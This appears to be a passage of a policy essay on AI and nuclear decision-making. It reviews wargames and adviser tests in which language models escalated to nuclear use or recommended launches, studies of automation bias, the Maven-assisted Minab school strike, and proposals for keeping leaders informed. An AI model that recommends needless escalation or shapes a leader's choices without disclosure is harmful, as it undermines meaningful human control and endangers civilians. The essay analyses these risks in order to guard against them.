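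The word "informing" in the 2022 policy extends the promise to the advice a president receives. But an officer could satisfy that policy by reading through an AI-generated list before passing it on, even with no time to check how the software had produced it. *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, from Pugwash, an organization of scientists concerned with nuclear disarmament, warns that a person who formally approves a recommendation at the end of the process may have "only nominal" control. According to Pugwash, control is meaningful only if decision-makers understand the system, can challenge it, have independent assessments, and have the time and authority to reject its recommendations.

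Time would be the hardest of these to provide in a missile attack. AI might process warning data faster, but Pugwash points out that verifying the results could use up the minutes gained.

Kahn and colleagues report that by October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on the responsible use of military AI in general. It urges governments to train people who use these systems or approve their use, partly to reduce automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice.

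### Payne's simulated nuclear crises

The best-known evidence on how language models handle nuclear options comes from *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games.

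In every turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted what its opponent would do. It then announced an intention and privately chose an action, which could differ from the announced intention. Both sides moved at the same time. They chose from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The models saw only a verbal description of each option, not the number Payne gave it to measure escalation. Tactical nuclear use (strikes on the battlefield) began at 450, a threat of strategic nuclear strikes was 850, and full strategic nuclear war was 1,000.

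At least one side reached 450 in 20 of the 21 games (95 percent) and 850 in 76 percent. The next table gives the results for each model. Each model played 14 times, counting its game against itself twice.

| Model | Reached tactical nuclear use (450) | Reached a strategic threat (850) | Reached strategic nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
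| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Gemini made the only deliberate all-out attack. GPT-5.2's two all-out attacks both resulted from the simulation's accident rule, which sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded campaign of tactical strikes in the other.

The 95 percent figure is easy to misread. King's College London's summary of the study, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, uses the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert, and describes crossing the tactical threshold as "less common". Payne's paper reports 20 of 21 games for each measure. The tactical figure may also overstate how often models used nuclear weapons, because a model that jumped from conventional fighting to a strategic threat would have passed the tactical threshold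 of 450 without using one. Claude described one such threat as "staying below actual nuclear use".

None of the models chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering. The mildest option they chose was to return to the starting line, which they did 45 times, in about 7 percent of their moves. Payne called this "somewhat alarming" and suggested that training might have made escalation easier for models to learn than giving in.

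A simpler explanation is that the scoring rules discouraged restraint. In each turn, the side that had acted more forcefully gained "territory" in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Models could choose restrained options, but one that made a concession while its opponent attacked would have moved closer to losing. The results are therefore better evidence of how models pursue victory under those rules than of what they would recommend to a president who wanted to avoid a war.

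GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 percent of its appearances in open-ended games and in all of its games with a fixed final turn. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. The deadline limited the number of turns but not the model's time to think. The model's situation was therefore more like that of a president who fears running out of chances to act than that of one who has seven minutes to decide.

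The main limitation is that these models played leaders rather than advising them, so no person read a recommendation, turned it down or asked for another option. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few for firm statistics on every finding. The developers have since replaced all three models with newer ones.

### Later tests with different rules

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), Dustin League and William Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, describe a small test that produced less escalation. AI players led two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute and could write their own moves and set their own goals. They carried out some nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and avoided it again after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

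They suspect that a game's objectives cause escalation more than the models' own tendencies do, but they ran each version only a few times and cannot be sure. Unlike Payne's game, theirs had no fixed menu and initially no assigned goals. They propose a few hundred runs with one model to separate the effects of these two differences.

Two other studies from 2026 used models as advisers. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models each advised a fictional state on the last move of a board game. The state had nuclear weapons and its opponent did not. According to the instructions, the state's leaders expected to win and there would be no retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians. Launching guaranteed victory. Even when the state was already winning, GPT-5.2 and three other models recommended a launch in all 30 runs in English, while Claude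 Opus 4.6 never did.

Jensen and colleagues, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the company Scale AI, used more realistic questions. Experts in international relations wrote 76 escalation scenarios, and eight models recommended one of five actions to a real nuclear-armed state: not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, but recommended threatening nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

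GPT-5.2 took part in three of these studies, so its results show how much the task matters.

| Study | What GPT-5.2 had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, open-ended games | Lead a state against a nuclear-armed rival | Crossed the tactical threshold in 17% of appearances |
| Payne, games with a deadline | The same, with a fixed final turn | Crossed it in 100% |
| Touchent, in English | Advise a state that has to win and faces no retaliation | Recommended a launch in 100% of runs |
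| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five actions to a real state | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

The same model chose nuclear weapons very often or very rarely depending on the situation and its instructions, so no single percentage from these studies can describe what an AI adviser would do in a real crisis. Whoever wrote the adviser's instructions would strongly influence the options it favored, much as Eisenhower's choice of aims determined the targets in SIOP-62.

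The advice also varied when the same question was repeated. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times and got the same answer all five times for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear action in others. Two officers who asked the same model the same question could therefore have brought a president different advice. Part of this variation came from a setting that makes a model's answers partly random. Engineers can reduce the randomness, but a more consistent model can still give bad recommendations. Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

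The models' recommendations also varied with the country they advised. On average, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31 percent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 percent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this a bias, because countries have different forces and policies, and some of the gap in recommendations may make strategic sense.

Touchent found that language could have a large effect on whether a model recommended a launch. When the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of runs in English and none in Japanese. Telling the model to reason in English more than doubled the English rate, to 93 percent. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37 percent. Five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition regardless of language, and the experiment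 used only 30 runs for each combination.

The order of the options had little effect on the models' answers to the escalation questions. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the five options each time, and the models chose each position about 17 to 23 percent of the time, close to the 20 percent expected by chance. In the surveys about Iran, the strike that people considered first did affect their final choice, but the models, unlike the survey respondents, saw all their options at once.

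When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of the escalation questions, the models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all question types, they usually proposed combining listed options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. A leader whose AI adviser is restricted to a fixed menu might therefore not learn that it would otherwise have rejected every option on the menu.

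None of these tests measures how experts would answer the same questions. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) does compare six models with human results in four crisis simulations with predefined actions. Such comparisons can show whether a model is more aggressive than people choosing from the same actions, but not how a person would use the model's advice.

### How people respond to AI advice

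Kahn and colleagues tested how future officers respond to advice from AI. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point had 7 or 10 seconds to identify the aircraft in each of several pictures as friendly or hostile. A human analyst or an algorithm then usually gave them a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. The cadets changed their answers 14 percent of the time. In an earlier run of the same experiment, 702 members of the public of similar age and education changed theirs 23 percent of the time.

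These two percentages combine responses to good and bad advice from both humans and algorithms, so they do not directly measure trust in AI. The cadets also had less reason to change their answers, because they were better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for individual differences and concluded that the cadets' trust in algorithms was better calibrated, possibly because of their training.

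This is encouraging for tasks like identifying aircraft, where trainees can practice and learn whether they were right. It is less relevant to a president, who would have little practice and no way to check which response was correct. Reliable software might make the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review that found people overrelied on automation more often when it was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

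People can also wrongly reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress. Requiring a human decision would not have prevented that error.

The European Leadership Network, a group of current and former European leaders, ran a simulation closer to a nuclear decision. Pogrebna and Paul (2026), in *Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making*, report the results. The participants included former military advisers, behavioral scientists, technology developers and policy professionals. Each group went through the same fictional crisis three times:

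1. In the first round, they had diplomatic options, intelligence updates and their own discussions.
2. In the second, the organizers added AI-generated misinformation, faked recordings or images, and cyber disruptions.
3. In the third, these remained, but an AI system also warned participants where bias might enter their decisions. The warnings did not recommend any action.

The simulation also included AI decision support that gave forecasts and threat warnings, often with graphs or confidence ranges. Participants tended to accept its output when it matched their views. "It confirmed what we were already thinking," one said. When the output contradicted their views, they were more likely to disregard it than to investigate why. Few groups reported asking what the model's assumptions were or how they would notice an error in it.

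If presidents behave the same way, an AI-generated package might more often increase their confidence in a choice than change the choice. Some participants thought this could be dangerous. For example, a forecast that war was unlikely might tempt a leader to take more risks.

But the evidence for this is weak. Pogrebna and Paul do not give the number of participants or any measurements of their decisions, and many of the findings are participants' opinions about how real leaders would behave. Every group also did the rounds in the same order, so participants may have behaved differently in the third round because they already knew the crisis. The workshop suggests what a proper experiment should measure, but it cannot show whether the AI warnings worked.

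In an Arctic wargame described in NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), an AI system played an opponent modeled on Russia against defense attachés from NATO countries, but did not write options for them to choose from. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia judged how realistically the system behaved.

None of these studies compared the choices of officials given an AI-generated list of responses with those of officials given a list from human planners. That comparison would provide the most direct evidence on AI-generated response packages. To test the effect of authorship alone, researchers would need to show both groups the same options and change only the stated author. A second experiment could then compare the lists that AI and human planners actually produce.

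### Maven and the strike on the Minab school

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the first large public example of AI speeding up American target selection. Palantir's Maven Smart System uses image recognition and other machine learning to combine data and identify possible targets. Kahn and colleagues report that before the war, an Army unit using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting group from the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had more than 2,000. They add that in Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

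Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). That averages one target every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, because many people could work at once and planners had probably prepared some of the strikes before the war. But the pace required either many reviewers or quick reviews.

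On the first day, missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Casualty figures vary, partly because some accounts count only children. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, cites a Bloomberg investigation that reported at least 123 children killed. Newsweek gives about 120.

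The cause is still in dispute, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. Erfan's article appeared in a partisan newsletter under a headline that the Pentagon blamed AI, but the officials Bloomberg cited blamed a combination of flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). David Petraeus, a retired general, gave his personal opinion in October that a human had made the final decision.

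These accounts can all be true. Maven could have processed old information as designed, recommended the school because that information was wrong, and passed the recommendation to a person who approved it. The strike would still have happened even though the software had no technical fault and a person made the final decision. The published reports do not show whether officers working without AI would have noticed the mistake. Strikes planned by human analysts have also hit the wrong buildings because of old maps and images.

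Maven reportedly used Claude, Anthropic's language model, at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A company may therefore know little about how a military customer uses its model, which would make it harder for outsiders to learn from an error.

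US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, later tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). An AI check could repeat the original mistake if it relied on the same old images, but might catch it if it used fresh images from another source. Officers exposed the false missile alarms of 1979 and 1980 with the same kind of independent check.

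Early American experiments with military AI in Somalia also give little support to the idea that AI targeting automatically protects civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose after AI was introduced and found no evidence that the technology had reduced it. The rise alone does not show that AI caused the harm, since the number and type of strikes may also have changed.

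Target nomination is only partial evidence about how a head of government would choose a response. An officer reviewing a target mainly has to decide whether the system has identified it correctly and whether an attack would be lawful. Better images can settle the first question. A president would also have to make judgments that no image could settle, about whether to fight at all, what the enemy would do next and how the war might end.

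The time pressure also differed. The United States chose when to begin its attack on Iran and how fast to proceed, and a commander could have dropped a doubtful target without stopping the campaign. A president who learned of incoming missiles would face a deadline set by the enemy. The president might have to choose among a few large packages, each with hundreds of targets, too many to examine one by one. If Bloomberg's account of Minab is right, people reviewing individual targets missed an outdated entry, and a president approving a whole package would be even less likely to notice such an error.

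## How far the comparison with AI-generated options holds

An essay in The New York Review of Books likened American and Soviet preparations for nuclear war to the mobilization plans of 1914, which generals thought nobody could stop once they had begun. A 2019 monograph from FDD, a Washington research institute, suggested a plan for cyber conflict modeled on the SIOP. Of the three works, *Machines, Bureaucracies, and Markets as Artificial Intelligences* (Danzig, 2022) comes closest to comparing a planning staff with software. Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, groups bureaucracies, markets and machines together because all of them reduce reality to narrow inputs and then look for patterns. The SIOP's planners did something similar when they divided 5,000,000 points among their targets.

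None of these works compares the SIOP with options that AI generates. The following argument from precedent is therefore a reconstruction:

1. Other people set the objective of the options before the crisis.
2. The leader cannot inspect the calculation behind the options in the time available.
3. Departing from the menu is costly.
4. The leader's approval still counts as the leader's own decision.
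5. Under these four conditions, a leader has much less choice than the formal authority suggests.
6. A leader who receives an AI-generated response package in a fast crisis will face the same conditions.

If all six statements are true, such a leader could decide whether to approve a nuclear attack but would have little influence over what it contained. In a surprise attack, the first four would have been true for Kennedy with SIOP-62. For AI, they are predictions that may be true for only some uses.

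### Who sets the objective

Kennedy inherited the aim of SIOP-62 from Eisenhower. An AI system's aims can come from written instructions, the examples engineers train it on and the measure of success they choose. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* proposes training war-gaming software on military doctrine, historical combat data and the plans that officers judged best in tactical discussions. Such software would tend to recommend what earlier officers would have done.

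Military writing on AI also contains assumptions that would be dangerous in a nuclear crisis. *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* assumes that commanders in every domain need to "act effectively and decisively first", and examines how AI could help them do so. That is ordinary advice for a tank battle, but software that followed it in a nuclear crisis would tend to recommend preemptive strikes.

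A leader could change a written instruction to an AI system in seconds, for example by asking for the fewest deaths on both sides instead of the most damage. McNamara needed almost fifteen months to get new options into the SIOP. The simulations described earlier suggest that a new instruction could change the advice a great deal, though preferences learned in training are harder to remove. But unless the leader knew what the existing instruction was and thought to replace it, the advice would still serve an objective chosen by someone else.

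### What a leader could check

Secrecy hid the SIOP's logic from most people, but the planners understood it and could have explained it. Kaysen learned enough within weeks to write a detailed criticism. A high security clearance would help someone much less in understanding a modern AI system. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, explains that such a system stores everything it has learned as a vast set of numbers, from which people generally cannot recover comprehensible rules. Lin also writes that statistics can show which inputs go with which conclusions, but cannot by themselves explain why a conclusion is right. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, notes that older rules-based software gives the same answer every time, while people cannot always reproduce the decisions of a neural network, the type of system behind today's chatbots.

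Software is easier to test than a planning staff. Engineers can run it thousands of times, change one input at a time and record what alters the recommendation, which nobody could have done with General Power. They would have to run these tests before a crisis, however, and on situations resembling the one that later occurred. A leader could also ask a language model to explain its advice, but the explanation might not describe how the model produced that advice.

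The two kinds of options can also differ in how much review they get. Officers spent months on each SIOP and senior officials approved it, while a package that software drafted two minutes ago may have had no human reviewer. But months of work did not guarantee independent scrutiny, since Power restricted other commands' tests of his plan. An AI-drafted option that outsiders had tested for six months could be better examined than anything in SIOP-62.

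In Lin's worst case, software handles every step from the satellites to a confident recommendation, and the person who decides has no other information. Lin thinks an AI system that combined all the warning data in November 1979 would "almost certainly" have taken the false alarm for a real attack. The records suggest that the result would have depended on the system's inputs. A system connected directly to the satellites and radars, which had detected nothing, could have found that their data contradicted the alarm, but with only the data on NORAD's displays it would probably have made the error Lin describes.

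Some useful evidence comes from outside the sensors. In September 1983, Messmer recounts, a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false and did not report an attack, because he doubted that the United States would attack with so few missiles and he knew the system was new. Engineers could build both considerations into software, but only if they thought of them beforehand.

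### The cost of leaving the menu

SIOP-62 could not be revised quickly, and AI might make quick revision possible. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* calls for software that keeps updating its analysis of a mission with live battlefield information. Kaysen had worried that after a false alarm the aircraft still in reserve might have the wrong targets. Software that gave those aircraft new targets within minutes would have solved much of that problem.

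Software might finish drafting a plan for a large new strike long before anyone could approve it or send it to the forces, because lawyers and planners must still review it. A government could speed up these later steps, but some of the time saved would come from shortening the review.

Hasty changes to a strike plan are also risky. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* warns that states will have to avoid blinding an adversary in a way that triggers a "dead hand", the name of a Soviet system for launching nuclear weapons quickly and automatically. If software added a command center to a target list without information about such a system, it could turn a limited strike into a general war.

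Many of the SIOP's limits would have remained even with better advice. Bombers in 1961 would still have been vulnerable on their runways, and the command centers of 1969 would have been unlikely to survive an attack. Chambers and colleagues recommended forces and communications that could better survive one. That would directly reduce the risk of waiting, whether people or an AI had written the options.

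Leaders can more easily choose an option outside the menu when they have more time. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, almost all of Kennedy's advisers recommended conventional air strikes, according to Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war*. Kennedy had days to decide and ordered a naval blockade instead. The argument from precedent is therefore strongest for decisions made in minutes and weak when leaders have days.

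### Whether approval would be the leader's own decision

In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement is not binding, and Lin notes that such promises leave it unclear whether human control extends to assessing warnings or recommending targets.

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that political leaders would neither hand the most important decision of their lives to an AI nor consult one about it. If that is right, the comparison with the SIOP has little practical importance.

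But AI could shape a leader's options without the leader consulting it. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) argues that AI in intelligence, surveillance and conventional military systems will influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its formal decision procedures, but he considered its use in neighboring systems "all but certain" and warned that decision-makers might not know about it. Kennedy at least knew who had written SIOP-62, whereas a future president might approve an option without knowing that software had drafted part of it.

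### Whether the four conditions take away choice

A patient who agrees to emergency surgery is in a similar position to the leader in the argument. The surgeon has chosen the treatment, the patient cannot check the reasoning, and there is no time to find another hospital. Most people would still consider the consent valid, because patient and surgeon want the same result and surgeons have a record of earlier operations. The four conditions do the most harm when the options serve an aim the leader does not share. Kennedy's advisers wanted to be able to spare cities and China, while the planners wanted to destroy the whole target list. No one has a record of success in nuclear war that could reassure a president the way a surgeon's record reassures a patient.

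The SIOP is also a single case in which several causes acted together, including short warning, vulnerable weapons, doctrine and secrecy, so their effects are hard to separate. SIOP-63 partly separates them, because new guidance to the planners gave a president more choice of targets while the weapons stayed much the same, though it still included no option for a small attack.

### The case for preparing options with AI

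Preparation lets people argue about options when nobody is in danger. Chambers and colleagues proposed a handbook for the start of any conflict with a nuclear-armed enemy. It would set out how agencies should gather information and develop options, adapted to the president's preferences. They also wanted senior advisers to train for their roles. They opposed giving up the ability to launch promptly because they thought that ability helped deter an attack.

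AI is better suited to drafting nuclear options in advance than to use in the last minutes of a crisis. Speakers at a workshop described by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2025) were less concerned about AI output that people could check without time pressure than about output meant for a rapid decision. Lin lists six conditions that each make a use of AI less risky. The table applies them to drafting nuclear options, and the answers are judgments, not Lin's ratings.

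| Lin's condition | AI drafts options months ahead | AI drafts options during an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes have minor consequences | No | No |
| Businesses use something similar | Only loosely | Only loosely |
| People have time to review the output | Yes | No |
| People can test the output against known facts | In part, such as whether a weapon can reach its target | In part, but with little time |
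| The rest of the system works without it | Yes, if planners keep their own skills | Yes, if older plans remain available |
| Safeguards can limit the worst failures | Yes, reviewers can delete a bad option | Barely, since nobody can recall a missile |

The two uses differ most in review and safeguards. Preparing options with AI months ahead would keep the SIOP's main advantage, but also its main weakness, which is that the options might not suit the crisis that occurs.

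AI might also save time. Breaking Defense (2025) describes how algorithms could process intelligence about a possible strike faster, which would give the president more time to decide. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, lists ways software could improve warning as well as speed it up. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or detect a faulty sensor. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the Space Force that used an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks.

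Software could shorten the three-minute assessment and the one-minute briefing in the earlier timeline for a 30-minute missile flight, but even if both took no time, the president would have only 11 minutes to deliberate instead of 7. Acting on satellite data alone would save more time. Comparing heat signatures might make that data more convincing, but the warning would still rest on one kind of sensor.

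A third possible benefit is that AI could suggest something better than a strike. According to 2024 research from the Carnegie Endowment, an AI assistant might offer unusual ideas, argue against the plan a group prefers, or check that leaders had considered every major alternative. It might also counter anchoring bias, the tendency to fixate on the first option. Hill and Gerras (2024) raise the still open question of whether an AI system programmed to minimize human risk could decide more compassionately than a leader. The tests in which language models could reject a menu of options slightly support the Carnegie Endowment's idea.

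*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (Peters, 2026) makes the most ambitious case. Peters, of the Heritage Foundation, wants AI to estimate how an adversary would react to each American option, as one input among several. In an invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons, and the model estimates a 68 percent chance of large conventional attacks on American bases, a 20 percent chance of no response, a 10 percent chance of a nuclear strike on Guam and a 2 percent chance of one on Hawaii. Peters concludes that if AI can predict such reactions better than people, it is irresponsible not to use it.

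Nobody could establish whether the 10 percent was right. To be 95 percent confident that the chance of a nuclear reply was below 10 percent, an observer would need to see 29 comparable attacks without one, since 0.9^29 is just under 0.05. No country has made such an attack on China since it acquired nuclear weapons. Messmer also points out that there is very little data from nuclear crises to train AI on, and that a system trained on other crises might misread the signals. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues more generally that commercial AI succeeds under institutional conditions that may not exist in war. AI might still do better than human experts, who lack data too, but the evidence to show this is missing.

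Simulations can at least produce ideas to examine. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes a structured crisis simulation, repeated hundreds of times, in which nuclear first use tended to occur when a country was about to lose a regional war, well before the state itself was in danger. The analyst had reached similar conclusions from tabletop exercises. That agreement is only modest support, because the models may have learned the same theories that human strategists bring to them.

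| Proposed benefit | Support so far | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation gives people time to review options | Planning practice; Carter's drill led to a clearer handbook | Some historical evidence, none of it about AI |
| Faster processing gives a leader more minutes | Software in development | Plausible, but without a published measurement |
| AI finds more restrained options | Models' answers when they could reject a menu | Weak evidence |
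| AI predicts an adversary's reaction better than experts | Simulations | Conjecture |
| AI reworks a large strike plan in a crisis | Proposed designs | Conjecture |

### Many plausible forecasts

An AI system could give a leader dozens of detailed accounts of how a crisis might develop, with maps and percentages. Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true as described. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. A leader who found every step convincing might easily overlook this.

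Repeating the simulation does not solve the problem. Suppose an enemy shows restraint in 720 of 1,000 runs. The estimated rate of restraint would be 72 percent, give or take about 3 points, but that margin covers only chance variation in the model's results. A million runs would shrink the margin without correcting any error in how the model represents the enemy.

*The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* explains why people may not correct such errors. Weather forecasters become good at predicting rain because they make many predictions and soon learn the results. Nuclear crises provide almost no such practice. The article also cites simulated war games in which more overconfident players were more likely to attack. Calabria (2026), in *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, fears that AI will make leaders overconfident in a crisis, for instance by persuading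 them that an enemy's forces are more vulnerable to a first strike than they really are.

A fictional crisis published by NDU Press (2018) illustrates how an AI system could accurately predict the effect of a nuclear strike without finding a way to prevent war. An American system gives 73 seconds' warning of Chinese missiles and recommends a limited nuclear strike, predicting that China will reply in kind but spare the American homeland. The prediction is correct, and millions of people die. At the peace talks, the Chinese claim that their own systems were only responding to other countries' movements.

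The worry about distorted judgment is mostly conjecture. No published experiment has given officials a large set of AI-generated nuclear scenarios and compared their decisions with those of officials who did not see the scenarios.

### One crisis with three menus

The figures in this example are invented. Country A's satellites report missiles flying from Country B toward A's missile silos. A's leader has six minutes to launch the silo missiles before they are destroyed, but radar cannot confirm the attack for eight minutes. A also has submarines at sea that will still receive orders after an attack.

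- The smallest strike that planners have prepared uses 60 weapons. If the attack is real, launching it now instead of waiting saves 2 million lives, because it destroys missiles that B has not yet fired. If the alarm is false, it starts a war that kills 50 million people.
- AI can draft a strike with 12 weapons. It saves 1.5 million lives if the attack is real and kills an average of 20 million if the alarm is false, since B may not reply with everything it has.
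- The AI system estimates a 5 percent chance that the alarm is false. A separate team of analysts says 30 percent, because only one kind of sensor has reported.

The table weighs the deaths from a mistaken strike against the lives saved by launching now, each multiplied by its probability.

| Strike | If the chance of a false alarm is 5% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 60 weapons | 0.6 million more deaths than waiting | 13.6 million more |
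| 12 weapons | 0.4 million fewer deaths than waiting | 5 million more |

With a fixed menu, the leader sees three prepared strikes, with 60, 150 and 300 weapons. Waiting is not listed, though it would be better than the smallest strike under either estimate. A leader who wanted to show restraint might choose the 60-weapon strike, just as some people in the no-launch survey apparently chose the least deadly option they had.

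**The AI-generated menu.** The software places its new 12-weapon strike first and shows the 5 percent estimate. On those figures, launching is slightly better than waiting. If the leader was going to launch anyway, the new option would reduce the deaths from a mistake from 50 million to 20 million. But a leader who would have refused the larger strike could be tempted to launch this one. Assume that the 60-weapon strike is the only one the leader could choose from the first menu, and the 12-weapon strike the only one from this menu. The second menu would then cause more expected deaths from false alarms if it made a launch more than two and a half times as likely.

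**The AI-generated menu with a no-launch option.** The leader also sees "do not launch" and "wait for the radars, then decide", with a note that waiting would sacrifice the silo missiles but leave the submarines. The analysts' dissent appears beside the recommendation. The 12-weapon strike is better than waiting only if the chance of a false alarm is below about 7 percent, so the disagreement over whether that chance is 5 or 30 percent matters more than the choice among strikes. A leader who gave the dissent even modest weight would wait.

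The software's recommendation also depends on the forecast of B's restraint. If a mistaken 12-weapon strike killed more than 28.5 million people on average, waiting would be better even with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Nobody can verify either the forecast or the false-alarm estimate within six minutes.

The drawback of the third menu is that, if the attack is real, waiting would lead to 1.5 million more deaths than the small strike. An adversary who expected A to wait might also be more willing to attack. The dissent helps only if the analysts use different data or methods from the AI system. A second copy of the same system would probably repeat the first one's mistakes, and analysts who objected to every warning would soon lose their influence.

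### How to present the options

Existing proposals mostly concern what leaders should know about the advice they receive. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support the development of nuclear options. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that decision-makers need tools to assess AI conclusions, because control over the final decision may not prevent a disaster. Chambers and colleagues want shorter briefings in language an elected official can understand, and procedures that do not press the president to decide. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* recommends that people explicitly consider why they might be wrong.

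Together with the experiments on menus, these suggestions point to a short cover sheet for every package:

- the objective, who set it and when
- which parts software produced, and when a person last reviewed them
- entries for not launching and for waiting, with the cost of each
- the assumption that would do most to change the recommendation if it were false
- any dissent, with the evidence behind it

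No one has tested such a sheet, and it would use up some of the leader's time to decide. An officer who reads out 150 words in a minute would use a sixth of the window in the example. The leader's preparation could cover the first two items, leaving the last three for the crisis.

Authors disagree about whether countries should adopt such rules jointly. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that would turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Lin doubts that anyone could verify limits on military AI, because satellites can photograph missile silos but not the code a computer is running. A government can change its own briefings without an agreement. It could try a cover sheet in the next presidential drill and record whether the president asks about the objective, chooses to wait or takes the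 first option listed.
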